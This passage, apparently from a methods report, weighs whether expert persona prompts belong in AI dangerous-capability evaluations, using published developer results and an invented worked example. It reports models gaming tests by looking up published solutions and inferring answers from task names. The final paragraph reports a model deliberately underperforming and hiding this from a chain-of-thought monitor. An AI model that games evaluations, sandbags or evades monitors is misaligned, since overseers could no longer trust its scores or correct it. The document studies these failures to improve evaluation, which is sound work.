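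A persona prompt would add less to OpenAI's evaluation because of how OpenAI scores refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra got 38 right, or 63.33%, against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted the 16 refusals and partial answers as correct, which raised the score to 90.00%. Excluding them, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A persona that made Astra refuse less could have raised the raw score a lot, but it would not have changed the conclusion, because OpenAI had already given Astra credit for every question it declined.

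Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the biology tests that refusals would have distorted, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Some testers found they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Testers also reported that the model rarely produced novel ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. These are impressions, not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that a user's expertise may matter more than telling the model it is an expert.

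Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the most explicit rule about elicitation. To treat a model as below a threshold, researchers had to show they could not get sufficiently useful results from it, even with enough resources to stand in for a realistic attacker. They had to test it without its safety training, do at least basic fine-tuning, and consider what an attacker could gain from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". Here, "expert prompting" presumably means prompts written by a skilled person, not prompts that tell the model it is an expert.

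The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no equivalent rule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Less is public about Google's tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google measures cyber ability with its own capture-the-flag challenges but does not disclose the scores.

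AISI's list of techniques, OpenAI's account of its capability tests and Anthropic's 2025 rule all mention prompts, but none specifically mentions personas. The evaluators may still use personas. None of these documents includes the full test prompts, and AISI's instruction to try every useful prompting technique would presumably cover personas.

### Safety margins

No evaluator can try everything, so a score just below a threshold is weak grounds for calling a model safe. The argument for safety needs something like this to hold:

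score + sampling error + allowance for untried methods + allowance for later improvements < threshold

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left a safety margin because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might steal and modify it, in the months after testing. Anthropic also made informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests, and admitted that such effects are very hard to estimate. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

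An expert persona usually adds zero to two points on questions with right answers, so it would use up only a small part of a sensible allowance. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached its highest level of biological capability. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, 0.40 against 0.60 on predicting how mutations change a protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells. These scores are not exam percentages, and nobody has published a persona's effect on them. But if a persona moved them as little as it moves exam scores, Astra would still have been below all three thresholds.

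Adding a persona also makes no difference when the developer has already made the cautious decision. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.81 is close enough to the threshold for a persona to matter in principle, but Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help people make known biological weapons.

### Scores that cheating has inflated

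Better elicitation can also inflate a score, because a model with more tools and attempts has more ways to find the answer without doing the task.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Each model had a command line, web search, and up to 30 minutes per task. When the prompt did not mention cheating, the models passed in 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). In 78 of those passes (37.1%), the transcript showed cheating, almost always a web search for the published solution. Clean passes, in which the transcript showed no cheating, made up 26.1% of all runs. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of them cleanly.

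The researchers counted a pass as cheated if the model tried to cheat at all, whether or not the attempt supplied the answer. The 37.1% figure may therefore include some tasks a model solved by itself.

They also tested two instructions against cheating. The stricter one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, and it cut the number of cheated passes from 78 to 11. Clean passes rose from 26.1% to 34.4%, a larger change than most expert personas have produced. The instruction gave the models no help with hacking, but it seems to have made them work on tasks whose answers they would otherwise have looked up.

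Claude Opus 4.8's results show why an evaluator should not simply count cheated passes as failures. Without an instruction, the model passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only 8 (35%) cleanly. With the milder instruction, it solved 20 (87%) cleanly. For an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability, the 35% is more misleading than the raw pass rate. It is better to treat a cheated pass as a missing result, which the evaluator can fill in by closing the shortcut and rerunning the task.

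Kouremetis and colleagues found that a few sentences about the rules changed how often a model cheated. They did not test personas, but a persona could plausibly change this too. The role of an elite hacker might raise the raw pass rate by encouraging shortcuts, while the role of a careful security researcher might raise the clean pass rate by discouraging them. Neither change would mean that the model had become more skilled.

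Scores can be too high even when the model doesn't look for a solution online. OpenAI describes an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. In a biology test where the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, some interim versions inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a setting's name that there was only one right answer.

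Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed developers' documents in July 2026. Four of the developers tested cyber ability, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. But OpenAI's September card describes checks for one cyber test, ExploitGym. The models worked offline, and a second model confirmed that each attack had used the intended flaw.

### The procedure, with an invented example

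Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can solve at least 55% of a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator has 240 tasks and wants to include persona prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator first writes down the threshold and the claim to be tested, which is that an attacker with ordinary skills, standard tools and four attempts per task could not get the model to solve 55% of tasks like these. The number of attempts should depend on who the attacker is assumed to be, because, as AISI points out, malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Fixing the number in advance also prevents a later argument about whether a score that took eight attempts counts. The evaluator then randomly assigns 80 tasks to development and 160 to confirmation.

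The evaluators next build a strong baseline. With a simple prompt, a helpful-only version of the model solves 24 of the 80 development tasks. In the failed runs, the command line cut off long outputs and the model often stopped to ask for permission. After the evaluators fix both problems and ask the model for a plan, it solves 34.

Before seeing any persona scores, the evaluator chooses two personas based on the test's description: "You are an expert in software exploitation" and "You are an expert in cybersecurity". The evaluator then records them with the planned analysis. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering evaluations in this way and reporting them afterwards.

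The controls, which include neutral text of the same length and an expert in tax law, run on the same 80 tasks.

| Prompt | Solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 34 |
| Expert in software exploitation | 39 |
| Expert in cybersecurity | 36 |
| Expert in tax law | 37 |
| Neutral text | 35 |

The model solves the most tasks with the exploitation expert prompt, but only two more than with the tax lawyer prompt, and differences this small could all be luck. The evaluator then tests the exploitation expert prompt on the 160 confirmation tasks, which were not used to write or choose the prompts.

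There the model passes 78 tasks (48.8%) with the plain prompt and 89 (55.6%) with the persona. The persona appears to add about seven points and take the model over the threshold. An evaluator who looked only at scores would report a danger that ordinary prompts had not revealed.

But the transcripts show that the model cheated in 12 of the passes with the plain prompt and 25 of those with the persona, mostly by finding solutions online. That leaves 66 clean passes with the plain prompt and 64 with the persona. Since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on, the evaluator blocks web access, removes the solution files and runs both prompts again. The model now solves 69 tasks (43.1%) with the plain prompt and 72 (45.0%) with the persona.

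The persona gained 13 tasks and lost 10, so the paired calculation is:

gain = (13 − 10) / 160 ≈ 1.9 points

standard error ≈ √(13 + 10) / 160 ≈ 3.0 points

The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. The evaluator has found no reliable effect to explain, so they do not need to run the controls on the confirmation tasks.

Reading transcripts takes care. Kouremetis and colleagues found that a model judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and gave the unresolved cases to a person. They also discarded one set of results because Grok 4.20, given the milder instruction against cheating, ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, often without using a tool. A persona prompt could also make a model stop early, and the score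 alone would make this look like a loss of ability. The AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts in its own testing, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives preliminary results from analysing them.

The final report should include every prompt the evaluator tried, word for word, with its score and the number of attempts, refusals, cheated passes and missing answers. It should also cover the personas that had no effect and the first run that cheating spoiled. A reader who sees only the 55.6% or only the 45.0% will misunderstand what happened.

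### What the same effort buys elsewhere

Running the persona on the 160 confirmation tasks took 640 attempts. The evaluator could have used them to give the plain prompt eight tries at each task instead of four. The evaluator could also have connected a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, but had put this off because it would take a week. Suppose the evaluator now tries both, with the cheating routes still blocked.

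| Method (invented results) | Attempts per task | Solved out of 160 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 69 | 43.1% |
| Exploitation expert | 4 | 72 | 45.0% |
| Solved by either of the above | 8 | 82 | 51.3% |
| Plain prompt | 8 | 81 | 50.6% |
| Plain prompt with debugger | 4 | 90 | 56.3% |

With the two prompts together, the model solved 13 more tasks than it did in four attempts with the plain prompt, but four more attempts with the plain prompt would have added almost as many. The debugger mattered more than the prompts. The model's score of 56.3% is above the 55% threshold, and although the margin of error extends well below 55%, the evaluator can no longer show that the model is under the threshold. Under a rule like Anthropic's from 2025, the developer would add the safeguards.

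Before the evaluator added the debugger, the case for safety had looked reasonable. The model scored 45.0% with the persona prompt, with a margin of error of 7.7 points, so the upper end was only 52.7%. That left 2.3 points to cover every prompt, tool and training method the evaluator had not tried, but the debugger alone raised the score by far more than that.

Real results also show large gains from extra attempts. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have solved about 96% of them. So most of its remaining failures must have been on tasks it almost never solves, where a fifth attempt would probably achieve little. Those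 tasks are the best place to try personas, if personas are worth trying in such a test at all.

The length of a run can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's experts had Astra search for and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model working together. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. With a target like this browser, the run would have counted as a failure under the Dreadnode study's 30-minute limit, which suited the much smaller puzzles in that study.

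In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning recovered hidden programming ability where prompting failed. However, fine-tuning needs correct examples and access to the model's weights or a training service. An outside tester who has neither can still add a persona prompt, which is one reason to keep persona prompts in the evaluation.

### Is a persona condition worth running?

The case for adding a persona prompt is that it is easy to write and anyone can use it. An attacker who cannot build a scaffold or fine-tune a model can still tell it to be an expert, so an evaluation should include a persona among its set-ups. Testing a persona that has no effect wastes some computing time, but omitting one that would have revealed a dangerous ability may lead the developer to release a model with safeguards that are too weak. Large effects are rare but do occur, as with GPT-4's 13-point gain on Object Tracking.

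Persona prompts are easy to write, but running them can take a lot of compute. The Dreadnode study used about 3.7 million tokens per task. At that rate, the 2,560 attempts in the invented example's persona work, including the controls and the repeated run, would use about 9.5 billion tokens. People also have to read the transcripts. The same comparison would be trivial to run on a multiple-choice test with 300 questions and short answers.

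Adding persona prompts can also cause false alarms. If an evaluator runs a plain prompt and three personas on 300 questions and compares the highest score with the threshold, the winner's curse can inflate that score by roughly two to three points. That is more than an expert persona usually adds, so more models would cross the threshold because of luck than because of the personas. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and a developer that overestimates a model's abilities would block its users' harmless requests needlessly.

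Confirming results on unused tasks removes most of the false alarms. The extra computing and staff time is harder to avoid, and it should decide where evaluators add a persona prompt. There is little reason to leave the persona out of a question set that is quick to run. On long tasks with tools, the evaluator should first fix the tools, allow enough time and attempts, and deal with refusals. If the score is then within a few points of the threshold, a separate persona condition makes sense.

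The evaluator can instead use the persona in some of the attempts already planned. If the plan allows eight attempts per task, two can include the persona, which gives the model a chance to succeed in a different way without adding attempts. But this gives only a rough estimate of the persona's effect, and if the persona hurts performance, the total score may be slightly lower than with eight plain attempts. Safety decisions usually depend more on whether the model can do the task than on which prompt helped.

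### What a null result supports

In the invented example, the evaluator can claim that one persona, tested on one model with these tasks and four attempts at each, probably added no more than about 8 points to a strong baseline. This is a weaker claim than "personas do not help". If the results changed on the same share of tasks, lowering the limit to 2 points would take about 1,400 tasks, even if the measured gain were zero.

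The claim also does not extend to personas with different wording, or to tasks where the evaluator marks a long written answer. If the evaluator tested a helpful-only version of the model, the claim does not cover the public version, because a persona might still make that version refuse less often. A later model, or a later snapshot of the same model, needs its own test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

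A null result for personas is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. The debugger in the example revealed much more than the persona did, and a model that scores the same with and without a persona may have deliberately underperformed both times. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.
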